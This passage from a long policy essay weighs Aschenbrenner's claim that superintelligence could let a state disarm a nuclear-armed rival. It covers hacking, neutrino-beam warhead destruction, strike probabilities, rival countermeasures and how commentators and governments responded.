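Neither result concerns nuclear command systems. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy simulates an ordinary company's network. The joint statement doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Launch procedures rely partly on secret codes that officials distribute in advance. If such a code is random and crews use it only once, there is no mathematical problem an AI could solve to find it. Other nuclear communications may use ordinary cryptography, but outsiders don't know how much they rely on it.

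The cryptographic discovery is still the best real example of the kind of advantage the early version needs. For a time, two American companies and their government knew of weaknesses that other governments may not have known about. A state could have exploited that lead by keeping quiet, but the companies and the government told everyone to replace the weak systems, which also helps America's rivals protect themselves. Such a secret might not last long anyway, since two laboratories made the discovery independently and Anthropic also said that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

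These results make superhuman hacking look much closer than it did when Aschenbrenner wrote, but they do little to weaken the objections about testing, redundancy and submarines. Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws in their own nuclear systems, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani urge governments to begin such reviews now. Defenders have an advantage because they own the software and can test it freely. But a country with weaker AI might miss flaws that the leader's models would find, and even a few months' difference could matter.

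### Deactivating warheads from a distance

A warhead has no outside connection, so deactivating it from afar would mean physically changing it through the metal, rock or water around it. Radio waves and ordinary particle beams would not get through. Neutrinos would, because they rarely interact with matter, but that also makes it extremely hard to do any damage with them.

Hirotaka Sugawara, a former head of Japan's main particle-physics laboratory, worked out one such proposal in some detail with Hiroyuki Hagura and Toshiya Sanami in *Destruction of Nuclear Bombs Using Ultra-High Energy Neutrino Beam* (2003). A giant accelerator would bring muons, which are like heavy electrons, to an energy of about 1,000 teraelectronvolts (TeV) and keep them circling in a ring. As the muons decayed, they would give off a narrow beam of neutrinos, which the operators would aim through the Earth.

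Neutrinos interact more often as their energy rises. At 1,000 TeV, enough of them would strike atoms in the ground just in front of the weapon to produce a shower of other particles, including neutrons. The neutrons would split some of the atoms in the weapon's plutonium or uranium, heating the metal. The weapon might melt, or its conventional explosives might go off and cause a nuclear explosion a few per cent of the intended size.

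The table compares the proposed machine with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the most powerful accelerator in operation. All the figures are approximate.

| | Neutrino machine | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of each particle in the beam | 1,000 TeV | 6.8 TeV |
| Length of the ring | 1,000 km | 27 km |
| Power | 50 gigawatts | 0.2 gigawatts for the whole laboratory |
| Cost | at least $100 billion | $5 billion |

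The ring might have to be even longer. With magnets like those of the Large Hadron Collider, its length would grow in proportion to the energy, to nearly 4,000 kilometres. A better way of accelerating the muons would not remove the need for a ring, because at 1,000 TeV a muon travels about 6 million kilometres on average before it decays, and it has to keep circling until then. Fitting the machine into a 27-kilometre tunnel would require magnets about 150 times as strong as the collider's.

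Money and electricity are not the main obstacles to the neutrino machine, because a superpower in the middle of an industrial explosion could afford it. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for a national missile defence is about 12 times the machine's cost. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the largest AI data centre might use 100 gigawatts by 2030, twice what the machine would need.

Building the accelerator within a two-year lead would be difficult. If 100 tunnelling machines each advanced 15 metres a day, digging 1,000 kilometres would take nearly two years, before anyone installed a magnet. Nobody has built a muon accelerator of this kind at any size. The Large Hadron Collider took about 14 years from approval to its first beam, even though it used an existing tunnel. A superintelligence could do the design work far faster, but the rival would see the construction and have years to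 respond, perhaps by attacking the ring, which can't be moved.

The finished machine would also leave the attacker with the old problem of finding the weapons. The angle at which the beam spreads is roughly

θ ≈ mc² ÷ E

where mc² is the energy equivalent of a muon's mass, about 0.0001 TeV, and E is the energy of the beam. This gives an angle of about one ten-millionth of a radian. After 10,000 kilometres the beam would be a metre or two across, so the operators would have to know where each warhead was to within about a metre. They could manage that for a silo. A submarine moving at 5 knots would cross the beam in about a second.

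The rival would also notice the attack when the first few warheads melted or partly exploded. The beam would have to destroy thousands of Russian warheads or hundreds of Chinese ones, and unless the machine could destroy nearly all of them within minutes, the rival could launch the rest.

The proposal shows that no known law of physics forbids destroying a warhead from the other side of the world. It is the only worked-out method of its kind, and it is far out of reach on Aschenbrenner's timetable. He might reply that he meant a technology nobody has thought of yet, and a few decades of research compressed into two years could produce one. But nobody can estimate the cost, range or building time of an unknown device, or say whether it could find its targets. Goldstein and Salib warn against underrating how much AI could change, and against assuming an AI that can do anything.

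## The nuclear premises the essays leave unargued

Aschenbrenner lists ways of disarming a rival but doesn't explain how they would fit together. The methods differ in what each would leave intact and in how much the rival could see beforehand.

| Means | What it could remove | What it would leave | What the rival might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Submarines at sea, if the attacker can also sink them | Silos and mobile launchers | Sensors in waters it guards |
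| Finding mobile launchers | Launchers in the open | Launchers in tunnels, submarines | New satellites, but not better image analysis |
| Small drones | Some launchers, bombers and leaders | Submarines at sea and most silos | Any drones that people found |
| Missile defence | Missiles that the survivors fire | Torpedoes and smuggled weapons | Interceptors, years in advance |
| Hacking | Warnings and orders, for a time | The weapons | Intruders, if it found them |

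Remote deactivation would leave a rival with no usable nuclear weapons, but nobody has a practical design for it. Each of the other methods would leave Russia or China with some, so an attacker would have to combine several. The combined attack would have to destroy or disable almost every weapon, and a leader would have to trust it before anyone had tried it. The rival would have to remain unaware and unprepared. The leader would also have to be willing to strike and be better off afterwards. *Situational Awareness* gives almost no argument that these conditions would be met.

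### Missing almost nothing

If a rival has 300 weapons and an attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others, an average of 300 × (1 − p) survive, and the chance that none survives is p³⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

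A 99 per cent success rate would be superb for most weapons, but against about 300 targets, with each outcome independent, it would leave at least one survivor about 19 times out of 20.

The attacker also has to defeat every part of the arsenal at once. Suppose it had a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of China's 475 silos and mobile launchers, and a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of two submarines at sea. It would destroy all the land launchers 62 per cent of the time and both submarines 81 per cent of the time, but it would destroy everything only about half the time.

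Real failures would come in clusters, which greatly changes the result. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the attacker has understood the rival's forces correctly, in which case it destroys each of the 300 weapons with 99.99 per cent probability. In the other 10 per cent of cases it has missed something important, such as a new kind of shelter, and its chance of destroying each weapon drops to 90 per cent. About three weapons still survive on average, but the chance of destroying all of them is now 87 per cent instead of 5 per cent, and a failed attack typically leaves about 30 weapons instead of about three. The 5 per cent figure assumes that failures are independent. If they are clustered, Aschenbrenner's "seems likely" could be true.

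The political scientist James Fearon gives the main specialist reply to claims like Aschenbrenner's, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps by sensors, missiles, software and people, and he can't see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance that they would all work. If 1,000 essential steps each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be only 37 per cent.

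Planners can add backups, though. If each of those steps had an equally reliable and independent backup, the whole plan would work 99.9 per cent of the time. The disagreement is therefore about whether the backups would share a weakness with the methods they replace. Missile defence is the most useful backup because it works differently from the earlier steps. If a strike destroyed 99 per cent of 300 weapons and the defence stopped 90 per cent of the missiles that the survivors fired, only one weapon in 1,000 would get through. The chance that none got through would rise from 5 per cent to 74 per cent. In the clustered example, however, about three of the 30 surviving missiles, each with one warhead, would still get through.

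Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, goes further than Fearon. In Fearon's summary, Geist argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard for any possible computer, and that the defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this might be going too far. That caution seems right, because an attacker needs only an approximate answer, good enough to hit every position where a weapon might be.

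### Trusting a plan nobody has tried

Aschenbrenner is an observer guessing who would win, whereas a president would have to decide in advance whether to attack, and the country would suffer for a mistake. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. The president might well doubt it, because certainty about the locations would require certainty that the system had identified every decoy, and nobody could rehearse the attack. Winter-Levy adds that acting on that information could mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

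More computing can't remove this doubt, because further simulations would repeat any mistake in the first ones. Suppose an AI's simulations show a 99 per cent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a one in five chance that they contain a mistake that would make the strike fail. The president's own estimate is then 0.8 × 0.99, or 79 per cent, and more simulations could raise it to at most 80 per cent.

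*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest gain that would make a first strike worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of making the attack. If I is small enough to ignore, a leader who fully believed the 99 per cent figure would need a gain of about 1 per cent of the damage. The gain would have to be 27 per cent of the damage at 79 per cent, and 19 times the damage at the 5 per cent in the table. The formula treats every failure as equally bad, although three surviving weapons would do much less harm than 30.

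Some parts of the plan are easier to test than these objections suggest. An attacker can practise hunting its own submarines and check an AI's predictions about where launchers will go against later photographs. After a year of correct predictions, a government might reasonably trust the tracking. It still wouldn't know how the rival would hide its launchers in wartime, or whether every part of the attack would work within the same half hour. Winter-Levy also expects armies to adapt much more slowly than the technology advances, because they have to test new systems and rewrite their plans. This delay is a problem if the attacker's lead is two years.

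Leaders might also trust such a plan too much. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that decision-makers who don't recognise the limits of AI may rely too heavily on its judgement, including in a crisis. In that case the lack of testing wouldn't deter the leader, and the strike might go ahead and fail.

### Beating the warning systems

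Aschenbrenner never mentions launch on warning in the nuclear passage and relies on the drones to go unnoticed.

Pimpale examines the problem in much more detail and thinks an attacker could probably solve it. To launch on warning, a country has to detect the attack, pass the information to its leaders, interpret it, send a launch order, fire, and get the missiles a safe distance away. A long enough delay at any step would make the launch too late. Missiles fired on a low path from submarines near the coast could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, and leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a launch. Pimpale roughly guesses that killing the leaders at the start would add about ten minutes to that. Pimpale considers defeating launch on warning the part of a disarming strike that depends least on AI, since most of the weapons already exist.

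The number of weapons is a bigger difficulty than the speed. The United States normally has eight or nine missile submarines at sea, with about 80 warheads each, or roughly 700 in all. Aiming two warheads at each of China's 343 silos would take 686, so nearly all of those submarines would have to be near China at the same time. Pimpale cites a 2006 study by Lieber and Press that suggested gathering more submarines without alarming anyone by keeping some at sea past their return date while others left on schedule. But the study's imagined strike on Russia used 2,890 warheads, over 1,000 more than the United States now has on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Greater accuracy would reduce the number needed.

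Launch on warning may also be a weaker barrier than it looks. An American official said in 1997 that U.S. policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating, and Pimpale suspects that Russia and China would probably wait for at least one explosion too. But both countries now say they may launch on warning, so an attacker couldn't count on them to wait.

A deeper problem for Aschenbrenner is that the attack needs secrecy, but Pimpale concedes that the missile-defence interceptors it requires would be hard to disguise. A surprise strike works best while the rival's launchers are still in their garrisons. A rival that watched the interceptors go into orbit could move its launchers out, send more submarines to sea and keep its missiles ready to fire. The attacker would then face the whole arsenal on alert, which Pimpale thinks even an AI-improved defence probably couldn't stop.

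An attacker could reduce the conflict by hiding advances that do not need hardware, such as faster analysis of satellite pictures. It might then build the shield openly and say it was meant only to stop limited attacks, as Washington does about the first phase of Golden Dome. But Russia already distrusts American missile defence and might not believe this claim.

### A rival that stands still

Aschenbrenner mentions that rivals might sabotage data centres, but in the nuclear passage those rivals do nothing to protect their weapons, although specialists describe many ways they could.

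The simplest response is to build more warheads and launchers and keep more of them on alert. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state could also delegate launch authority, automate retaliation, or threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in a remote place. Enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. The bombs would never leave the country, so missile defence would be useless against them.

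*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds nuclear weapons that agents smuggle into the attacker's country before a war, and a "salted" bomb that a state would set off at home to spread radioactive fallout. Fearon asks why a country that can't keep out drugs would be able to keep out small nuclear devices. He also passes on a colleague's idea that missile submarines could hide in Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no hostile navy could follow them. This would suit Russia better than China, because Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep. An even cheaper option would be for a launcher crew to choose its next hiding place by rolling dice. A superintelligence couldn't predict the result, but it might still find the crew by watching it drive there.

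| Countermeasure | What it would help to defeat | Added danger |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads, on higher alert | An attack with limited numbers of weapons | More chances for accidents and false alarms |
| Sharing launch authority | Killing the leaders, cutting communications | A launch that the government didn't want |
| Automatic retaliation | The same, and delays caused by hackers | A war started by a technical fault |
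| Smuggled weapons | Missile defence | Theft, or a war if the other side finds them |
| A stockpile to detonate at home | Missile defence | Deaths in countries that had no part in the war |

The home-detonation threat is the least convincing of these. A government would have to persuade its enemy that it would kill many of its own people first. Pimpale notes that most of the fallout from a salted bomb would land nearby, and estimates deaths in the other country at tens of thousands to millions. An attacker might also destroy the bombs before they went off, since they would be large and stationary.

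Most of the others would make accidental war more likely. Pimpale writes that in 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call in the middle of the night saying that hundreds of missiles were on their way. A minute before he planned to telephone the president, a second call told him it was a false alarm. An automatic system might have launched before the second call. A retired Soviet general said that the Soviet Union briefly considered full automation and rejected it as too dangerous.

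Small increases in yearly risk add up. For illustration, if a country's countermeasures raised the yearly chance of an accidental launch from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance over ten years would rise from about 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear states are more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are less confident in their ability to retaliate, and Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts AI-assisted military decisions as a separate danger to deterrence, alongside better intelligence and faster autonomous weapons.

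Aschenbrenner could answer that the rival would be too slow. Winter-Levy agrees that the outcome depends on how fast AI gives the leader new weapons and how fast the threatened state adapts. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts Aschenbrenner's answer for countries without strong AI, and expects the United States eventually to outgrow Russia and the smaller nuclear powers, even if Russia's arsenal stays intact for a time. But on disarming China, Aschenbrenner's main concern, it concludes "Probably not", because China could use its own AI industry to strengthen its forces.

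The speed argument also implies that a rival with little time would choose the countermeasures most likely to cause an accident. New submarines and tunnels take years to build, while a government can delegate launch authority or put its missiles on a hair trigger almost at once.

### How much damage is too much

Aschenbrenner promises victory "without taking significant casualties" but doesn't say how many casualties would be significant, and the surrounding paragraphs don't support the claim.

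In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought among specialists. Most academics think that the relative size of the surviving arsenals hardly matters, because even 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating. The United States government has long held the view strategists call damage limitation, that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. A strike that destroyed 90 per cent of China's 620 warheads would leave about 60, and a defence that stopped 90 per cent of those would let six through. A planner who believed in damage limitation might consider that a great improvement, but at up to a million deaths for each large city, it would not be a victory without significant casualties.

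North Korea is imperfect evidence that a few nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger power. Fearon points out that the United States has thousands more warheads, yet it can't safely invade North Korea or make Kim Jong Un give up his nuclear programme. But he also notes that North Korea could do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles, which might also deter an invasion. The United States also has much less to gain from invading North Korea than Aschenbrenner thinks it would gain from winning the AI race. Pimpale suggests that countries already at war, and authoritarian governments, might accept losing a city or two.

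A stronger argument for Aschenbrenner is that a country might never fire the weapons that survive a strike. Suppose the strike destroyed nearly all of its weapons but left its cities standing. Its leaders could launch their last few missiles, knowing that the attacker would then destroy the cities, or they could negotiate. Pimpale thinks a president in this position might rationally choose to negotiate. But Aschenbrenner's drones would also attack the enemy's leaders, the people able to surrender. A submarine commander who had lost contact with the government and believed the country no longer existed would have little reason to hold back.

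### Being able to strike and gaining from it

For some years after 1945, the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union with little fear of nuclear retaliation, but it didn't. Winter-Levy gives several reasons, including public opinion and the fear of starting another war. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports that several senior officers argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a planning exercise. Eisenhower objected to the number of dead, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." For this reason, Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder might plausibly use it.

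The weapons Aschenbrenner describes might make the decision to attack easier. Drones that broke missile launchers would kill far fewer people than the bombs Eisenhower had in mind. Pimpale estimates that even a nuclear strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions if the warheads were accurate enough to be very small. The moral barrier of the 1950s is therefore weaker evidence of what leaders would do in the 2030s than it first appears.

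Aschenbrenner prefers a deal to a war, but a secret weapon can't pressure a rival into a deal. The leader would have to show that the rival's weapons were useless, which would help the rival design countermeasures. Pimpale thinks that revealing the capability could avoid bloodshed if the rival gave in, and that the leader's faster research would keep it ahead of any countermeasure. The second point might be true of countermeasures that depend on research, but it is less likely to be true of simple ones, like giving more officers the authority to launch.

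Fear could push a government to strike even when the odds were poor. The first-strike formula assumes no loss from waiting. If waiting has an expected loss W, perhaps because the rival might destroy the leader's data centres, the gain needed for a strike falls to (I + (1 − π) × D − W) ÷ π. Fear could also push the weaker side to strike, even if that fear was mistaken. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state which believed its rival was about to neutralise its weapons might feel an "imperative to strike first".

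Disarming a rival also wouldn't guarantee control of it. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had an overwhelming technological advantage in Vietnam and over the Taliban and lost both wars. These were long occupations against enemies without nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about whether a disarmed government would give in to a threat and better evidence that ruling a defeated country is hard.

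The leader might, however, gain a great deal without disarming anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state overpower others while nuclear deterrence still worked, from a "strategic monopoly", which would end that deterrence. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with the best AI could win most proxy wars, but that the loser could still protect its own territory. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the weaker country can win if it cares more about the result.

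Aschenbrenner could be right that coming second in AI would be very damaging, even if he is wrong about nuclear weapons. But his claim of "complete dominance" depends on the strategic monopoly.

### Pimpale's case for a practical disarming strike

Pimpale makes the most complete case that AI could allow a disarming strike, even without superintelligence. The longer version is set in the mid-2030s, when AI does most programming and routine office work and either the United States or China has a clear lead. The attacker must defeat launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop the missiles that remain, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that the expense of doing all this on the necessary scale has prevented it, not any law of physics.

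The case therefore depends on whether AI can make military hardware about ten times cheaper. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. Most of this pays for desk work. Even if AI cut both to nothing, total costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by 70 to 80 per cent.

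Pimpale answers that much of the price of parts pays for design and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. Military equipment should offer larger savings because it involves more paperwork and more expensive staff. The example is persuasive for electronics made in small numbers. It applies less well to rocket fuel or to digging missile silos, which Pimpale does not expect AI to make much cheaper.

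Pimpale imagines an attack without warning in peacetime, when only a handful of submarines would be hard to find. Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the plan workable because the other layers then don't have to be perfect.

A submarine that escaped would be the worst case, since it could fire about one missile a minute from a single place. Pimpale assumes that each missile in such a salvo would require 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so stopping ten would take 100,000. This is a cautious assumption, since the American Physical Society estimates 1,600 to 3,600 per solid-fuel missile. Pimpale is much more optimistic about price, expecting 100,000 interceptors to cost about $20 billion including launch, or $200,000 each. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for Golden Dome comes to about $24 million each including operation, 120 times as much.

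Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to carry out the plan once its AI lead was large enough. Only the lower end of that range would fit Aschenbrenner's two-year lead. Pimpale's assessment of missile defence allows three to five years for construction.

Pimpale argues in AI Frontiers that a large AI lead would also defeat the usual responses. A lagging country could build more silos, but each would cost more than the leader would spend to counter it. It could ask for a treaty, but the leader would have little reason to sign one. It could sabotage the leader's AI programme, but only before the lead became too large. The argument is strongest where both sides compete to build similar equipment, and weaker for decoys, delegated launch authority and smuggled bombs, which need little new technology and which the leader couldn't defeat just by building more interceptors.

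The article's other argument doesn't depend on the plan working. Pimpale expects governments to react as soon as they believe AI could make their weapons less effective. They would build more weapons, allow less time for decisions, rely more on launching on warning, and threaten each other's satellites, AI companies and chip factories. Fearon thinks a disarming strike is very unlikely to work, but he too warns that attempts to restore deterrence could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues add that AI systems are harder to count than missiles and that tests of their abilities are unreliable. Two governments could therefore each conclude from the same evidence that they were ahead, and each might enter a crisis expecting to win.

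## How commentators and governments received the claim

Early reviewers of *Situational Awareness* mostly argued about whether AGI could arrive by 2027, whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and whether the United States should race China to build one. Few discussed the nuclear passage, although Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends heavily on it. His broader idea, that superintelligence brings military dominance, spread much further. Pimpale writes that people working on AI policy often assume it without saying so, and attributes much of this to the essays.

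### The first replies

*Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, a reply from soon after the essays came out, raises three objections about money and politics and never mentions nuclear weapons. It argues that companies might not pay for AGI if they expected spies to target them and a government to take the result, that officials might not notice in time to take over, and that AI companies that shared Aschenbrenner's expectations might hide their progress to avoid a takeover. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, introduced the essays with the claim that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage", but its introduction left out the claim about nuclear forces.

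The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the military claim and thought Aschenbrenner had, if anything, understated it. In his June 2024 commentary, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he set aside his doubts about the AI forecasts and considered what would follow if they were right. He concluded that a lead of a few years would be "massive overkill", and that this was clear without knowing exactly how it would play out physically.

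Confidence that a superintelligence would win a war doesn't show that it could carry out a disarming strike. Anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing the moves, and this is a reasonable way to argue about conventional war. But a disarming strike is more like winning without losing a single pawn, so predicting its success requires some idea of how it would be done.

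Mowshowitz also discussed a question that affects whether a rival would be caught by surprise. Patel had asked whether a company might use its first automated researchers only to improve AI, so that outsiders noticed nothing until everything changed at once. Aschenbrenner expected a more gradual change, in which AI moved into other jobs and then into robotics. Mowshowitz thought Patel had a strong point, because a company wary of its own government would have good reason to delay any visible use of its systems until nobody could respond.

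A rival that noticed nothing would keep its launchers in their garrisons, which would help an attacker. But a company hiding its progress from the US government couldn't also be helping it plan a strike. The government owns the submarines, missiles and satellites, so the strike could not happen until officials knew what the AI could do, and by then many more people would know the secret.

The newsletter article *The AI guys meet national security*, published the week after the essays, is mostly about politics. Its author found it strange to fear China in a world of superintelligences that might not care about nationality. The author mentions the nuclear claim only once, remarking in brackets that immunity to nuclear attack "rules in a first strike".

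The remark is a little unfair, since Aschenbrenner doesn't recommend a strike or say that a country becomes immune as soon as it reaches superintelligence. But it does point to something he passes over, which is that only missile defence, of the methods he lists, would protect the leading country without an attack. Sensors that find submarines and drones that sabotage launchers give no protection until that country uses them or threatens to. The advantage he describes is therefore mostly an ability to strike first.

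### A prediction that could start a war

Deogin (2024) took the nuclear passage more seriously than the other early critics did, and was mainly concerned with how the claim might affect governments, whether or not it was true. Deogin's post, *Against Aschenbrenner*, appeared in July on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers include many people who work on AI safety.

The post draws on securitisation theory, from the field of international relations, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and an audience accepts that extraordinary measures are justified. Deogin gives the example of a coal power station near a border whose pollution kills ten of the neighbouring country's citizens a year. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the power station, but if a missile launched from the same place killed five people,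 it might seriously consider bombing the launch site.

Deogin relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that the great powers tended to fail when each treated the threat as a matter of its own survival rather than everyone's. Deogin argues that Aschenbrenner encourages this, and counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essays against six of "humanity". Word counts are weak evidence, and Aschenbrenner believes that an American lead would protect everyone. Deogin accepts that this belief is sincere, but expects that acting on it would look the same as nationalism.

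The argument about nuclear war is stronger. If several nuclear powers believed that superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", one of them might attack before a rival built it, even if the belief were probably false. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival's AI project will disarm it, and considers that as bad as a nuclear war. If attacking the project's data centres had an even chance of stopping it, the attack would cut the risk of being disarmed from 10 to 5 per cent. The attack would look worthwhile if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war.

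Deogin then argues that the United States could avoid such a war only if it could defeat China's deterrent before China knew that the United States was close. That seems unlikely for a project costing as much as Aschenbrenner expects, unless the Chinese government had failed to grasp what superintelligence could do. But in that case China wouldn't be racing, and the argument that America has to race would no longer hold.

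This criticism is not quite conclusive, because China could be racing for economic reasons and still underestimate the danger to its submarines and launchers. Aschenbrenner also considers the risk of attack. A stronger criticism is that he relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter an attack, and carrying out that threat would be extremely dangerous.

Deogin adds that war seems to be the default outcome in *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about competition over advanced AI. This is suggestive, but a game's outcomes depend partly on its designers' assumptions.

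Deogin also thinks the nuclear claim makes cooperation more likely than Aschenbrenner allows. If a race would lead to war before anyone won, both sides would be better off not racing. Deogin compares the situation with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. It failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not give up building one until the Americans gave up theirs. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give up an advantage it already has.

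In the comments on Deogin's post, Stephen Clare objected that it treated a question about incentives as a choice between narratives. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty but rejects it because either side could break out too easily and would gain too much by doing so. Deogin conceded that Aschenbrenner had given the option slightly more thought than the post acknowledged.

The nuclear claim strengthens both arguments. If superintelligence could disarm a rival, a government would lose more from an uncontrolled race and would have more reason to sign a treaty, but it would also gain more by cheating. A treaty would then depend on whether each side could detect a secret project in time, and neither writer settles that question.

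The same thread contains one of the few early technical objections. The commenter jacobjacob, who agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's empirical claims, singled out the small drones as implausible. He or she argued that drones of that size would have too little battery capacity to do much that was useful, unless molecular-scale machines changed this. The commenter still thought AGI could plausibly affect nuclear deterrence by other means.

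A 20-gram drone might fly about 115 kilometres on today's batteries, so the objection is strong against a swarm that flies in from abroad. It is weaker against drones smuggled close to their targets, like those Israel's agents used in Iran.

### In Washington

Ivanka Trump, whose father was then running for president again, shared the essays in September 2024, within months of their publication. *Fortune* cites her in describing how the series went viral. Her post discussed the forecasts of AGI and superintelligence but not nuclear forces. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to the attention her post brought, accepts much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but not his policy. It argues that AGI might not be controllable and that cooperating with China would serve American interests better than confronting it.

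On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to and acquire AGI.

The agreement between Biden and Xi addressed the danger that a machine might launch a country's own weapons. A few weeks earlier, General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, had similarly said that AI could help with nuclear decisions but must never make them. Neither statement addressed Aschenbrenner's concern that AI might help a rival destroy a country's nuclear forces, including its submarines, even if humans made every launch decision.

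The Commission's proposal resembles the government project that Aschenbrenner had predicted five months earlier. That doesn't prove he inspired it, since many people in Washington were already comparing AI with the atomic bomb. The Commission also claimed less than he did. It referred to AGI, meaning systems at least as good as people at all cognitive tasks, and didn't mention disarming China.

Congress has not created such a programme. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* says that commercial deals and looser export controls have gone against the security crackdown he expected. A government that believed a lead of a couple of years would neutralise its rival's nuclear weapons would have a strong reason to keep advanced chips from that rival. The looser controls suggest that American officials either didn't believe the claim or gave it little weight compared with trade.

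### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the most prominent policy paper to repeat the nuclear claim, appeared in March 2025. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper describes "superweapons" that could bring either dominance below the nuclear level or a strategic monopoly that would end deterrence.

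The table compares the methods Aschenbrenner lists with those in two later accounts. The 80,000 Hours column comes from the introduction to the interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, which summarises what some theorists believe.

| Method | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | 80,000 Hours, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Yes | Yes | As part of locating every weapon |
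| Finding mobile launchers | Yes | Yes | As part of locating every weapon |
| Small drones | Yes, in the largest role | New drones, but not against nuclear forces | No |
| Missile defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Perhaps | Against infrastructure, not nuclear forces | Against command networks |
| Deceiving the enemy | In the interview only | Yes | No |
| Deactivating warheads remotely | Yes | No | No |

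Later commentators gave drones a smaller role in disabling nuclear forces than "Situational Awareness" did. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include "next-generation drones" among the weapons that leave a rival's nuclear deterrent intact. Delaney discusses miniature drones mainly as an example of a method unlikely to succeed completely. Pimpale's detailed plan for a disarming strike uses accurate nuclear missiles and orbiting interceptors.

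Later versions of the claim that drop the drones are more believable in one way, because they rely on technology closer to what exists than mouse-sized machines that can damage a silo. But the drones were also Aschenbrenner's answer to launch on warning. Without them, the attack is less like the quiet victory in the essays, because the attacker has to use missiles that satellites can see, probably with nuclear warheads, and a president has to approve a nuclear attack.

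Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer no more evidence than Aschenbrenner did that these methods would work. The only reference in their paragraph on possible superweapons supports the idea of a "fog of war machine" that would use AI to produce elaborate deceptions. A defender could use the same machine to hide its launchers. They also note that the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, failed to produce an impermeable defence despite heavy spending, but they don't explain why AI would change that.

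"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) words the claim more carefully than "Situational Awareness". It suggests that AI systems "might be able to pinpoint" all of a rival's nuclear launchers, and it calls a missile shield "a defensive superweapon possibility". It also allows for "unknown unknowns".

### The Aztecs and the conquistadors

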